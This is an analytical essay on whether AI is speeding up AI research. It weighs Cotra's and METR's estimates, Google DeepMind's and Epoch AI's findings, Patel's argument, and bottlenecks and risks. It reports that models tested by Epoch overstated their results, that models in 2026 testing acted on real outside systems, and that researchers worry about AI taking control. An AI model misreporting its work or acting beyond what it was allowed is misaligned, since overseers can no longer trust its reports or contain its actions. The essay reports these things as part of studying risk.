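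Finding a better method takes both work by researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a formula in which the two are equally important, so if computing power stays the same, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of the work. To make discoveries three times as fast, a company then needs nine times as much work. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times. She raises her estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

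Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times, which is close to this figure but only weakly confirms it because it is self-reported.

The result depends heavily on the formula, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1, meaning that more work can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If the elasticity were 0.5, unlimited research work could only double the rate of discovery, but Cotra's calculation requires a factor of at least 2.5. So if METR's estimate is right, either AI's work replaces experiments quite well, or AI also helps researchers learn more from each experiment.

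### Google and Epoch find less

Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company had found no significant speedup in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

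In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) describes this as AI helping scientists design, train and debug its successors.

Both statements could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be doing a lot of useful work just to keep progress at its old rate. Things may also have changed since the October report. But the October finding is stronger evidence for now, because Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement to compare with the steady index, and a company's chief has reason to describe its methods favourably.

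In October, Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) reports that the models ran experiments costing thousands of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent one.

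This is compatible with METR's finding, because a model that can't invent a good method alone can still write code, run tests overnight and find bugs for someone who has an idea. But Epoch's result suggests that people were still supplying much of the direction in October, and overstated results would be a serious problem in a laboratory where nobody checked them.

### Patel's argument from mathematics

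Earlier this year Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, mainly because of how fast AI improved at mathematics. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours.

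Patel argues that AI is even better suited to AI research than to mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept such as a group is worth more to them than the answer to an obscure question. AI companies mainly want methods that work, so a machine that tries thousands of known ideas in new combinations would be enormously valuable to them even if it never produced a deep idea.

His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Many researchers had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, would help models process long texts. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas has argued to Patel that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, persistence and wide reading might have been enough to invent it.

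Cindy Wu objected on X that defining a good measure is most of the work of making AGI, since a model will exploit any measure that is slightly wrong. Patel replies that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Another would be how quickly it masters a new video game. He adds that improvements in learning tend to carry over to other tasks, as when the transformer, built for translation, turned out to be good at generating images.

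Patel concludes from this that narrow progress would soon become general. AI that was superhuman only at AI research could make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting models would learn other jobs. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

The link between the narrow skill and the general one seems weakest. Predicting text better has improved models at nearly everything so far, but a model can get better at new video games without learning to notice that a client is unhappy. Patel's argument depends on researchers, or their AIs, finding a way for models to learn on the job. It gives a reason to expect them to search much faster, but no way to estimate how much searching is left.

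#### Chips, experiments and weak spots

An idea for a better training method is of little use until someone has trained a model with it. Suppose a company's chips allow 100 experiments a month and one in ten leads to an improvement. If an AI suggests a million more ideas, the company can still run only 100 experiments a month. If the AI doubles the success rate by choosing better experiments, the company gets 20 improvements a month instead of ten, and it could get at most 100, if every experiment succeeded.

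AI could partly get around this limit by designing smaller tests or stopping hopeless ones early. But some methods that improve small models don't improve large ones, so a company still has to try the best candidates at full size. Those runs also use chips that the company could otherwise use to serve paying customers.

In the September discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, says that each new model catches up with people in some areas. Research is then limited by whatever the model is still bad at, such as judgement or checking its own work, so a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make a researcher 100 times as productive. Schulman finds it hard to predict how many more times this cycle will repeat.

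Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* lists other bottlenecks, including cost and the need for data that can come only from people and the real world. Patel cites a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers do without expertise in any other field.

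That is a good reply for text, which already exists in vast amounts, but it is less convincing for skills nobody has recorded, such as how a robot's fingers should move or how a particular office does its accounts.

Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the strongest evidence here against the sceptics, though Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the possible bottlenecks. A limit that doesn't matter at twice the old pace could also matter at five times the old pace, because the need for chips and experiments would grow.

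### Harm from one user or one error

A useful product usually needs many users to make much difference. An app that saves each user $50 a year needs two million users to save $100 million a year. One successful attack on a large hospital group could do that much damage, and the attacker would need only one copy of a capable model.

Harm from errors also depends on how much work the models do rather than on how many customers they have. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful once in ten million tasks. A firm that gives it 1,000 tasks will almost certainly never see this, but a company that runs 50 million tasks a year on its own research should expect it five times a year, even if it has never released the model. In 2026, models being tested at several companies acted on real outside systems, and METR has investigated one of these incidents.

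Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model's power depends on the access people give it. They also argue that defenders can use AI, for example to find flaws in their own software before criminals do. The cryptography case supports the second point, because the first people known to have found the weaknesses reported them. Companies can help by letting defenders use a strong model before anyone else.

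Both replies have limits. People may not know what access they have given a model, and a company that wants a model to do research has to let it use chips, code and sometimes the next model. Internal deployment can therefore give a model more power than most customers would. As for defence, a software company can send a fix to every user overnight, but replacing encryption takes years. If 99% of 100,000 organisations have switched, an attacker can still target the other 1,000.

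The most serious worry is that AI takes control. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks this could happen within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Many researchers think that timeline is far too short. But if a model ever became able to take control, the danger would begin inside the company that built it, before the model was released.

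### What still needs wide use

A result can have a large effect without wide deployment when only a few people need to act on it, or nobody does. Examples include a proof, a warning to governments, faster research inside one company and many kinds of harm. But most of the benefits that economists try to measure, such as higher output in hospitals, schools and construction, require a great many people to change what they do.

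A company could try to get around this by keeping its best model and selling only what the model makes, such as software, films or engineering designs. But somebody would still have to build what the designs describe.

Faster AI research can shorten these delays only indirectly, by producing models that are more reliable, learn on the job or control robots better. Mowshowitz separates the time until an AI has a particular ability from the time until it affects the physical world. If Patel is right, the time until an AI has the ability could shrink to a year or two. The time until it affects the physical world would also shrink where the delay comes from a lack of ability, but not where it comes from something like a year-long drug trial.
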